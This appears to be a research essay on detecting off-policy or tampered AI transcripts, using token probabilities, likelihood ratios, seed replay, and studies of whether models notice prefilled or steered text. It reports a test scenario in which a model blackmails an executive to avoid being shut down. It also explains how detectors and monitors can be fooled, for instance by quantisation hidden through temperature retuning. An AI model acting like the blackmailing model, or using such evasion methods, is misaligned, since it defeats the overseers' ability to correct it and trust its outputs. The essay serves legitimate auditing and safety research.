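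Minima also vary a lot by chance. The minima of the five sets of plainly sampled replies differ by a factor of 18, although the same model chose every token in the same way. Suppose $F(m)$ is the share of probability held by tokens less likely than $m$. In 90% of samples of $N$ tokens, the value of $F$ at the minimum is between $0.05/N$ and $3/N$, a range of almost 60-fold. The minimum itself varies as widely if $F$ is proportional to $m$, and more than 3,000-fold if $F$ grows only with the square root of $m$.

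The beam search and the fixed bonus both interfered with the reply, but their minimum token probabilities are within the range for plain sampling. Only LogitTilt's minimum is outside that range, at 13,000 times that of a single plain attempt. The floor explains only part of this difference, because without it LogitTilt's minimum was still 48 times the highest for plain sampling, probably because sharpening makes rare tokens rarer. Among these methods, interference was visible in the minimum only when the minimum was unusually high.

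### Comparing two explanations

An improbable token counts as evidence of tampering only if tampering would have made it more probable. The standard measure of the strength of such evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the text under one production method divided by its probability under another. An auditor multiplies this ratio by the odds they gave the first method before seeing the text to get their updated odds.

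The importance weights used by Angell and colleagues are also likelihood ratios. The inverse of a weight measures the strength of the evidence that a reply came from the steered proposal rather than the target. If steering makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, the ratio is about 14,000 to 1 in favour of steering, even though no single token looks odd.

For a floor, the calculation is simple. Let $f_t$ be the share of the target's probability below the floor at step $t$. A floor added to plain sampling removes that share and scales up the rest, so for a text with every token above the floor,

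$$\frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{floor})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{no floor})} = \prod_{t} \frac{1}{1 - f_t}.$$

If $f_t$ is always 0.1%, a clean text of 750 tokens is only 2.1 times as likely with a floor as without one, but a clean text of 7,500 tokens is about 1,800 times as likely. A floor would have made any token below it impossible, so a single such token reduces the ratio to zero and is evidence, in this comparison, that nobody used a floor.

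Now suppose the auditor suspects that someone replaced one token at an unknown position and let the model write everything after it. The suspect could have picked any of the $N$ positions, so the ratio is an average over them:

$$\frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{one token replaced})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{plain sampling})} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{r(y_t)}{p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}.$$

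Here $r(y_t)$ is the probability that the suspect would choose that token. The factor $1/N$ corrects for searching the whole text for its worst token.

In a text of 750 tokens, the least probable token might have a probability of $10^{-8}$. If the suspect would pick any of 100,000 tokens at random, $r$ is $10^{-5}$ and the token contributes 1.3 to the ratio, which is almost no evidence. If the token is "goblin" and the suspect would choose that word one time in 100, it contributes about 1,300. If the text had 75,000 tokens instead of 750, that contribution would fall to 13.

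If the target model wrote the text, the likelihood ratio averages at most 1, so a false alarm with a ratio of 1,000 or more can occur in at most one text out of 1,000. This limit holds for any alternative the auditor specifies before seeing the text, provided the auditor didn't select the text. If the text is the most striking of 100 attempts, the limit rises to one in ten.

### The patterns that methods leave

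A *forced opening* makes the first few tokens improbable and leaves the rest ordinary. One of the proposals that Angell and colleagues use has this form, since a steered model writes the opening and the target continues. Attacks concentrate on openings because, as Lin and colleagues observe, safety-trained models put most of their probability on refusing, so a search for harmful replies has to explore improbable tokens, especially in the first few steps.

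An average over the whole reply can hide this pattern. Suppose a 250-token reply begins with a five-token prefill in which each token has a probability of 0.001, and the remaining tokens have a geometric mean probability of 27%. The geometric mean for the whole reply is 24%, and every token passes the floor. But the five opening tokens together have a probability of $10^{-15}$. If the auditor thinks someone writing a prefill would have a 1 in 100 chance of choosing this opening, the likelihood ratio in favor of a prefill is $10^{13}$ to 1. The auditor doesn't need to correct for position, because a prefill always comes first.

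The transcripts from LogitTilt should not show this pattern, because its prefill never appears in the reply.

A *fixed token bias* scatters words related to the behaviour through the text. In the version that Skapars and Manino tested, the software prompts the target model for words associated with the behaviour and records the probabilities for the first word of the answer. It multiplies the logarithms of these probabilities by a constant, here 0.5, and adds the result to the target's logits at every step. If one word is 10,000 times as likely as another to start the list, the bias multiplies its probability relative to the other word by 100. The bias is the same whether or not the word fits the sentence, and the paper's sample transcript repeats one word only a few words later.

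A bias can be detectable even if none of the boosted words is very improbable. Suppose each of four goblin-related words has a probability of 0.025% at every step, or 0.1% in total, and the bias multiplies their combined odds by 20. A 250-token reply would contain an average of 0.25 such words without the bias and about five with it. Five occurrences give a likelihood ratio of about 29,000 to 1 in favour of the bias, although each word's probability is 2.5 times the floor. The list of words must be drawn up in advance, because an auditor who picks out the most frequent unusual words after reading a reply will find a bias in almost any text. Conditional probabilities also matter, because goblin-related words become more likely once a conversation has turned to goblins, even without a bias.

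The floor in *Steering with a floor* raises the minimum token probability, as the table shows, and leaves a sharp cutoff. A large plain sample should contain tokens with probabilities just above and just below 0.0001, but a sample made with the floor contains none below it. The position of the cutoff can also help identify the sampling rule. A fixed floor cuts at the same probability at every step, top-k sampling at the same rank, and top-p sampling at the same cumulative probability.

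An edge shows that something truncated the distribution, but truncation is common in ordinary services. To distinguish steering from plain sampling with a probability floor, the auditor has to guess the steering prompt. The auditor can then compute how many times more probable LogitTilt makes the text with that prompt, but if the guess is wrong, the ratio may be small even for steered text.

Prompt attacks leave no such pattern, because the target model samples the reply in the usual way. That explanation doesn't apply to replies written by another model, and the best evidence on those comes from the BLOOM-WILT transcripts.

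### Text from another model

Skapars and Manino scored the BLOOM-WILT replies of all four target models, covering all eight behaviours, under each unmodified model. Each cell in the table gives the geometric mean in per cent, followed by the minimum as a fraction.

| Text written by | Scored under Llama | Scored under Phi | Scored under Qwen | Scored under Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.4; $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 27.5; $3.3 \times 10^{-14}$ | 23.6; $4.5 \times 10^{-9}$ | 7.7; $7.4 \times 10^{-20}$ |
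| Phi-4-mini | 25.1; $6.2 \times 10^{-11}$ | 43.0; $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ | 28.5; $3.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | 10.5; $4.5 \times 10^{-18}$ |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15.1; $1.8 \times 10^{-13}$ | 18.9; $8.0 \times 10^{-11}$ | 41.8; $9.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 12.4; $2.1 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.5; $8.6 \times 10^{-12}$ | 17.1; $2.2 \times 10^{-10}$ | 22.2; $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$ | 44.0; $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |

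Qwen's text has a geometric mean of 41.8% under Qwen and 12% to 19% under the other three models. Its minimum is at least a million times lower under each of those three than under Qwen. In all four rows, the geometric mean is highest under the model that wrote the text, so it identifies the author.

The least probable token in Phi's text has a probability of $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ under Phi and $3.5 \times 10^{-10}$ under Qwen, so an auditor who relied on the minimum token probability would wrongly attribute the text to Qwen. Skapars and Manino describe the minimum as noisier than the means.

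The gap between the means of 41.8% and 18.9% is 0.79 nats per token. If Qwen and Phi both split a reply into 250 tokens, this adds up to 198 nats, a likelihood ratio of about $10^{86}$. The two models have different vocabularies, so a careful comparison would use the probability of the whole text under each model instead of an average per token, but with a gap this large the choice would rarely matter.

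The test makes attribution look easier than it is for two reasons. First, steering had sharpened the text, and the choice among rounds had favoured replies that were probable under their own model, so ordinary replies would probably have a smaller advantage. Second, the four models come from different companies. In another experiment, Skapars and Manino replaced both distributions in LogitTilt with those of Qwen3.5-2B, a smaller relative of the target. The resulting text had a geometric mean probability of 39.5% under the target, compared with 27.8% for the target's own plain replies. Sharpened text from a close relative can therefore score higher than the target's unaided text.

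A low score is also more useful for ruling out a model than for identifying the author. Text from all three other models scores low under Gemma, so a low score indicates that Gemma probably didn't write the text, but not which model did. To identify the author, an auditor has to include it among the models used to score the text.

The diagonal of the table shows the lowest token probability in each model's replies when the same model scores them. BLOOM-WILT's floor should have kept every token at or above $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$, and Skapars and Manino write that it did so for every model except Phi. That would be true if the published minima were fractions, but the table gives them in per cent, and after conversion all four are below the floor. Qwen's minimum is 4% below the floor, Gemma's is 25% below, Llama's is 27 times lower, and Phi's is about 900,000 times lower.

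Phi's minimum probably comes from plain samples. The tuned steering strength was zero for two of its eight behaviours, and the LogitTilt results for those two are identical to those of the baseline, which had no floor. A quarter of Phi's transcripts therefore seem to be plain samples, which would probably contain some very rare tokens. The other three models were steered for every behaviour, so their minima need another explanation.

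### Innocent causes

#### Numerical differences

Two programs can run the same model on the same text and get different probabilities. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a test in which a Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token. The model gave 80 different answers, when it should have given the same one every time.

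Researchers who train models by reinforcement learning usually generate text with one program (an inference engine such as vLLM) and compute the training updates with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such text is called on-policy but is not, because the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the log-probabilities from two such programs. The difference was small on average but close to 1 for a few tokens, meaning that one program gave the token almost three times the probability the other did.

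Rare tokens are the most exposed. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, assume that the logits from the two programs differ by at most $\epsilon$ and prove that, for small errors, the log-probability of a token with probability $p$ changes by at most

$$2\epsilon(1 - p).$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the log-probability of a token with a probability of 0.99 can change by only 0.001 nats, but that of a very rare token can change by 0.1 nats, which changes its probability by about 10%.

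The errors are also biased. A rare token is more likely to be drawn when the sampling program overstates its logit. When another program scores the text, that overstatement disappears, so the token tends to look less probable than it was when it was sampled. Li and colleagues derive this bias assuming the errors are random and independent, and they note that others have observed it in practice. Taking the minimum over many tokens makes the bias worse, because it picks out the token with the most unfavourable error.

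This could explain two of the puzzling minima. Under the bound, Qwen's would require a logit error of only about 0.02, and Gemma's about 0.14. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding can easily produce errors of roughly this size. Skapars and Manino list two engines, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, and a token drawn just above the floor in one could easily be just below it in the other. Llama's minimum would require an error of more than 1.6, which is too large for ordinary rounding to explain.

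Engineers can remove these differences. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) made two engines do their arithmetic in the same order, and the engines then gave identical probabilities for every token in a test with Qwen3-8B. A simpler precaution is to save each token's probability when the model samples it, though the auditor should still check which probability the software saves. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists top-p sampling and "processed" log-probabilities as a separate source of mismatch and recommends reporting the distribution that the software sampled from.

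#### Different token splits

The cross-model test suggests another explanation for Llama's minimum. Each model has its own tokeniser, so scoring a reply under all four models means splitting the text into tokens again. If Llama originally generated a word using an unusual split, the standard split might contain a very improbable token.

Cutting a reply short can cause a similar problem. The audits stopped each reply at 250 tokens. If the scoring software then added the token that marks the end of a reply, that token could fall mid-sentence, where it would be very improbable. An auditor who finds a very improbable token should therefore check what it is before drawing any conclusion from it.

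#### Missing instructions

When the scorer leaves out the system prompt, words that the prompt called for can look inserted. Suppose a games company instructs its chatbot to play a goblin shopkeeper. Scored without that instruction, the reply's greeting and its repeated mentions of goblins are improbable, and an auditor could mistake them for the effects of a prefill and a token bias. If the auditor scores the reply again with the instruction, most of those tokens should no longer be improbable. Without the system prompt, it is hard to rule out that the prompt explains them.

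#### Wrong temperature

In the four-token example, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases token D's probability from 0.005% to 0.10%. A 750-token sample then has about a 54% chance of containing a D, but an auditor who assumed a temperature of 1 would calculate a 4% chance. When the assumed temperature is too low, rare tokens usually appear more often than expected throughout the text and have no common theme. The auditor can score the text at several temperatures to see which makes it most probable.

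#### Faults in the service

An improbable token can come from a fault in the software that serves the model. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and stopped the software from sampling the most likely tokens. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, which would have been extremely improbable under the intended model, even though no one had tampered with anything. Such a reply is still a real failure for the developer, because users received it.

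### Verifying that a service runs the right model

Karvonen and colleagues work on *inference verification*, in which a customer checks that a company is running the model it advertises with the promised settings. A company could save money by, for example, storing the weights less precisely (quantisation). Like an auditor, the customer has the transcripts and a trusted copy of the model. The customer has to distinguish a real change from harmless numerical noise.

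They find that a single token usually carries too little information for a reliable decision, so they average a score over many tokens. They also cap the highest scores so that a few extreme tokens don't have too much influence, which is nearly the opposite of relying on the minimum. A lower cap works better for detecting quantisation, which affects every token slightly, and a higher cap works better for detecting bugs that affect a few tokens badly.

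Karvonen and colleagues found that a dishonest company could manipulate the average surprisal, which is the obvious score to use. They quantised Llama 3.1 8B, then adjusted the sampling temperature until the average surprisal matched the original model's. Detectors based on the average then did little better than chance. The same adjustment can also manipulate an audit's arithmetic mean, as the temperature correction to LogitTilt showed.

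Other methods compare whole distributions of replies. Karvonen and colleagues describe one that takes one reply from the service and about 100 from a trusted copy, then checks where the service's reply ranks among them. If the two models are the same, every rank should be equally common over many prompts. Another method compares two sets of replies directly and needs only their text.

Tests that compare a set of transcripts with ordinary samples suit a customer better than an auditor. An auditor selects transcripts because they show a rare behaviour, so even an unaltered set will differ from typical replies. The test could wrongly flag that difference as tampering.

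### Replaying the random choices

Karvonen and colleagues' method avoids this problem by using the random numbers behind each choice of token. Inference engines generate these numbers from a seed, so anyone with the seed can reproduce them. To draw a token, many engines, including vLLM, divide each logit $\ell_i$ by the temperature $\tau$, add a random number $g_i$, and take the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to drawing each token in proportion to its probability.

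The checker repeats the calculation with the same seed and gives the token $c$ in the transcript a score of

$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + \tau g_i) - (\ell_c + \tau g_c).$$

The score is zero if the replay picks the same token as the transcript. Otherwise, it measures how far the transcript's token fell short of the replay's choice. A small gap is probably numerical noise, but a large one needs an explanation.

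In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. 300 tokens were enough to identify a model quantised to 4 bits almost perfectly, while subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000. Detecting faults such as quantisation from average surprisal took roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Retuning the temperature did not prevent detection by replay.

The detector did not perform best in every comparison. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, harmless differences between two types of graphics processor were large enough to hide a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Average surprisal did detect the change, because a higher temperature shifts it directly. Karvonen and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by giving more weight to rare, large deviations, and they recommend running several detectors together.

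They did not test steering, but the replay should be very sensitive to it. In the earlier LogitTilt example, with four tokens and a strength of 3, a steered draw and a plain draw that share the same random numbers would pick the same token only about 27% of the time. A few dozen such positions would be enough to tell the two apart, even if every token passed the floor and the averages looked normal.

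The replay also provides evidence that the model generated the text, which no score of the finished text can provide. Karvonen and colleagues make this point about a rival approach, in which the company supplies a compressed record of the model's internal activations. A dishonest company could write any text, run it through the proper model and record activations that match perfectly. The record therefore proves only that the model processed the text. Token probabilities have the same limitation, since an auditor can compute them for a paragraph that a person typed.

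An auditor could therefore publish the seed, settings and software version with each transcript that is supposed to be on-policy. Skapars and Manino already report the seeds they used for each round of sampling. A developer with the same software could rerun the conversation and see whether the unmodified model produces the same text. A company would have to let customers set the seed for its live service, and outsiders could still check only models with public weights.

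A successful replay would show that the model wrote the reply unaided, but not how many seeds the auditor tried before finding it. Someone who tries 10,000 seeds and publishes the one that produced a goblin has a genuine on-policy transcript of a behaviour that may occur once in 10,000 replies. The auditor should report the number of seeds tried along with the one that worked.

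## Whether models notice text they would not have written

Many safety tests put text into the model's side of a conversation and then check what the model does next. An auditor might write a first reply full of goblins, present it to the model as its own, and send the user's next message. This lets the auditor test a rare situation without waiting for the model to produce it. But if the next reply contains no goblins, the auditor can't tell from the transcript alone whether the model would have dropped them even after a first reply of its own, or dropped them because the first reply didn't read like its own work.

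Off-policy text can therefore spoil a test even if the unmodified model samples everything that follows it. A misaligned model that recognised that turns had been inserted could behave well for the rest of the test and pass. Steered text raises a similar concern, because the steered first reply in BLOOM-WILT's three-turn conversations is part of the context for the other two.

### A test with harmless choices

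In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) define *prefill awareness* as a model's ability to tell text it produced in the current conversation from text in its own turns that someone else supplied or changed. They measure *detection*, in which the model, when asked, correctly reports that some of the text in its earlier turns was not its own. They also measure *resistance*, in which the model abandons the inserted position as it continues and returns to its usual answer, with or without a comment.

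Wang and colleagues tested models on trivial choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games, because harmful text would make a poor test. If a model won't continue a prefill that announces a plan to take over the world, it may have recognised the text as foreign, or it may refuse to continue anything of that kind. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions, and removing duplicates left 1,527. Each model answered seven rewordings of every question, and the researchers kept, for each model, only the questions on which it made the same choice all seven times. For Claude Opus 4.5, that left 652.

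They then inserted an argument for the other choice as a piece of unfinished reasoning, as about the first 25 words of an answer, or as a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final decision. In the main experiment, the model under test had written the insertions itself when instructed to argue for a given choice. The text was off-policy only because of the prompt used to generate it, much like the text that LogitTilt's behaviour prompt produces.

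Eight models had enough stable preferences to test. The table gives the results for Opus 4.5 when the insertion argued against its usual choice.

| Inserted text | Flagged as inserted | Flagged, but followed anyway | Resisted, but not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never flagged its own untouched text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected more of the insertions, flagging 89% of the inserted reasoning and 66% of the inserted openings, with a false alarm rate of at most 4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost nothing.

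These rates probably understate what models can do, because the models had to answer without reasoning first. When the researchers let Opus 4.5 reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning rose from 72% to 96%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on inserted text and on untouched text, so guessing scores 50%.) But models rarely mention inserted text unless asked. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced turns in existing conversations and asked models to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement, and they seldom did.

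### What gives the text away

Style matters most for detection, at least in Claude models. Wang and colleagues had other models reword the insertions without changing the argument, which multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 but made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. When the model writing the insertions had five of Opus 4.5's ordinary answers to imitate, Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0%, and from 9% to 0%.

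Rewording the insertion had little effect on resistance. Across the eight models, the odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32 times higher when the insertion argued against the model's usual choice. This is partly a result of how resistance is measured, because a model that always stated its usual preference would count as resisting only when the insertion disagreed with it. A model can therefore count as resisting without noticing the insertion.

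Some cues are artefacts of the test. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged inserted reasoning, it cited an odd structure 97% of the time, mainly a visible tag marking the start of the reasoning. The researchers had added the tag because closed models don't accept prefilled reasoning, and Opus rarely writes such a tag when asked a casual question. For inserted openings, 77% of its explanations cited an unfamiliar voice and 57% cited claims it would not make, such as having tasted a snack. These explanations may not give the real cause, but the rewording experiment also suggests that style is a cue.

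Text in an unfamiliar style is usually improbable too, so these results could reflect token probability. Wang and colleagues don't report the probabilities of their insertions, but one of their side experiments suggests that low probability alone is not enough for a model to flag an insertion. They rewrote insertions entirely in capitals with strings of exclamation marks, which must have made at least the first few tokens very improbable as an answer to a casual question. Gemma 3 27B flagged only 1% of these, compared with 33% of the insertions in pirate dialect and 96% of those in a cutesy internet style called "UwU". Gemma's weights are public, so anyone could compute the probabilities of all these insertions and check whether the model flags the least probable ones most often.

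### Evidence from inside the model

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for recognition in the model's internal workings, mostly in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They first measured entropy in five chat models as each read all five models' answers to the same 20 questions. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token in models of about 70 billion parameters and close to zero at about 2 billion. They also tested OLMo-3 32B at several stages of training. The base model showed no gap, but one appeared after the first stage of chat training.

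Part of the effect comes from surprise. The researchers took a fixed context, added one token and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. Write $S$ for the token's surprisal, $H$ for the entropy before it and $\Delta H$ for the change in entropy. The results lay roughly on a straight line:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta.$$

The fraction on the right is zero when the token's surprisal equals its expected value under the model. When the slope $a$ is positive, a more surprising token leaves the model less certain about what follows. On web text $\beta$ was near zero, but in a chat it was strongly negative, so even a token with the expected surprisal made the model more certain. Steering the activations towards the pattern associated with high surprise also raised the entropy, which is good evidence that the pattern helps cause the change.

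An improbable insertion can therefore change the scores of the tokens after it. If it raises their entropy by 0.2 nats per token, their expected geometric mean probability falls by about 18%, even though the target model samples them all in the usual way.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also asked the model directly whether its reply had been prefilled. They paired vague requests with specific ones, such as "Think of a food" and "Describe haggis", and began the reply to the vague request with words from the model's answer to the specific one ("Haggis is"). In a system prompt, they told the model that there was a 50% probability that researchers had written the start of its reply, and asked it to answer the question, look for signs of prefilling and give a verdict. In five of the eight subjects they tried, the model reliably detected prefills of 4 to 15 tokens, giving the verdict "prefilled" a probability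 of 0.56 to 0.99.

As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. The researchers next replaced the cache entries for the vague request with entries for the specific one and left the reply unchanged. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. The researchers could also make the model deny having written a reply that it had written freely, by giving it the cache entries for a request on a different topic. This worked in all eight subjects, though in some only when they changed the timing of the swap.

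The swap could change the verdict even when the researchers made it after the reply was complete. The model therefore seems to check its reply against a topic it had settled on while reading the request, and to do so only when it has to give a verdict. To test whether surprise played a part, the researchers split the swap's effect into two components. The component along the internal directions for surprise and entropy did not change the verdict, while the rest had the full effect.

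So the model's verdict did not depend on the representation of surprise that influences its entropy. Still, a reply that departs from the planned topic is usually improbable as well. Asvin G. and Lindsey also cite a 2025 study by Ackerman and Panickssery, in which perplexity poorly predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would claim a text as its own. Their own evidence on verdicts comes from one model and eight pairs of simple prompts, and they told the model what to look for.

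*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar result that Anthropic found in Claude models in 2025. The experimenter prefilled a reply with an out-of-place word and asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said it had not. But if the experimenter had earlier added the activation pattern for that word to the model's internal state, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Adding the pattern after the prefill did not have this effect. An auditor scoring the word under the unmodified model would get the same probability in each case, so the model's answer must depend on something other than that score.

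The same technique can test whether a model notices steering. Lindsey asked models whether they could detect an injected concept, and Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting, with no false alarms in 100 control trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mentions a study in which light finetuning taught models to detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy, so a future model might notice the kind of activation steering that Angell and colleagues use to estimate rare failures.

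### Hand-written edits and resampled ones

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by using words the model itself produces at that point. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with ordinary editing in four models that write out their reasoning before they act. In the main scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers took the reasoning from runs that ended in blackmail and added sentences that might prevent it, such as an expression of doubt or an ethical concern.

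Some of the sentences were hand-written, and others came from other models or from the same model's reasoning in other runs. For comparison, the researchers had the model continue from the same point many times and kept the sentences with the intended meaning. These resampled sentences had much larger effects on the final decision, sometimes eliminating blackmail, while the effects of the other edits clustered near zero. The model carried on as if nothing had changed after 24.5% of the hand-written sentences, 27.6% of those from its own other runs and 11.4% of the resampled ones. The model's own sentences had little effect when they came from another context, so a familiar style was evidently not enough to make a sentence influence the decision.

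The reason to prefer resampling can be put in terms of probability. Let $x$ be everything before the inserted sentence, $Z$ the set of sentences with the intended meaning, and $B(x, z)$ the behaviour probability after sentence $z$. To learn what the model does after raising a doubt of its own, a developer needs the average

$$\sum_{z \in Z} P(z \mid x, z \in Z)\, B(x, z).$$

Resampling estimates this average, provided the filter picks out the right sentences. A hand-written edit gives $B(x, z)$ for a single $z$, possibly one that the model would almost never write.

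The experiment doesn't show that the models noticed the edits. A model generates a resampled sentence from the reasoning before it, so the sentence may be more relevant than a stock expression of doubt, and that alone could explain its larger effect. Macar and colleagues also call text on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it, which is a looser standard than requiring that the model sampled it.

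At least one anecdotal report describes a model openly remarking on an edit. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to correct its own factual errors and inserted the corrections partway through its replies. The model sometimes commented on the inserted text and addressed a "you" who had corrected it. This happened more often early in the project, when the researchers wrote some of the corrections themselves. They no longer see it and do not report how often it happened.

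Even without such remarks, the inserted corrections changed what followed. The full method cut false claims by 58%, and 35 of those percentage points came from the effect of earlier corrections on the rest of the reply. Prasad and colleagues think the corrections made the model more cautious. In about 3% of replies, a mistaken correction near the start led the model to keep retracting its own statements.

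### Objections and silence

A model may object to the content of inserted text without recognizing that the text was inserted. Wang and colleagues repeated their test with 331 questions about ethics and traits such as power-seeking. Opus 4.5's resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertions fell from 67% to 53%, close to chance. Its explicit objections described the question as loaded or the earlier answer as its own mistake. An auditor who treated resistance as evidence that the model had recognized the insertion would have been wrong in most of these cases.

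The same doubt applies to their more realistic tests. Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of transcripts in which the assistant had already taken seriously misaligned actions. But the researchers had no transcripts of such misconduct that Opus had produced unaided, so they could not measure how often it would deny writing its own. They could measure this on coding tasks, where Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 was more likely to say it had written transcripts in which the task had succeeded, whether or not it had written them. The testing software had left hidden formatting tags in one set of transcripts, and removing them substantially changed how often Opus 4.5 said the text was its own.

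A model's failure to flag a reply is even weaker evidence. Opus 4.5 flagged 9% of the complete replies that the researchers inserted and none of its own. It was therefore 0.91 times as likely to leave a reply unflagged if someone had inserted it as if Opus had written it, so the lack of a flag should hardly change the auditor's odds. For a model that never flags anything, the ratio is exactly 1. Text that a model doesn't flag can also be off-policy. The imitated insertions that Opus almost never flagged, for example, came from a prompt that told the model which side to argue.

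A better check is to compare the model's behaviour after an inserted opening with its behaviour after similar openings it wrote itself. The auditor can collect these natural openings by ordinary sampling if the model sometimes produces them unaided. For the rarest behaviours there may be none to collect, and that is when auditors have most reason to use a prefill.
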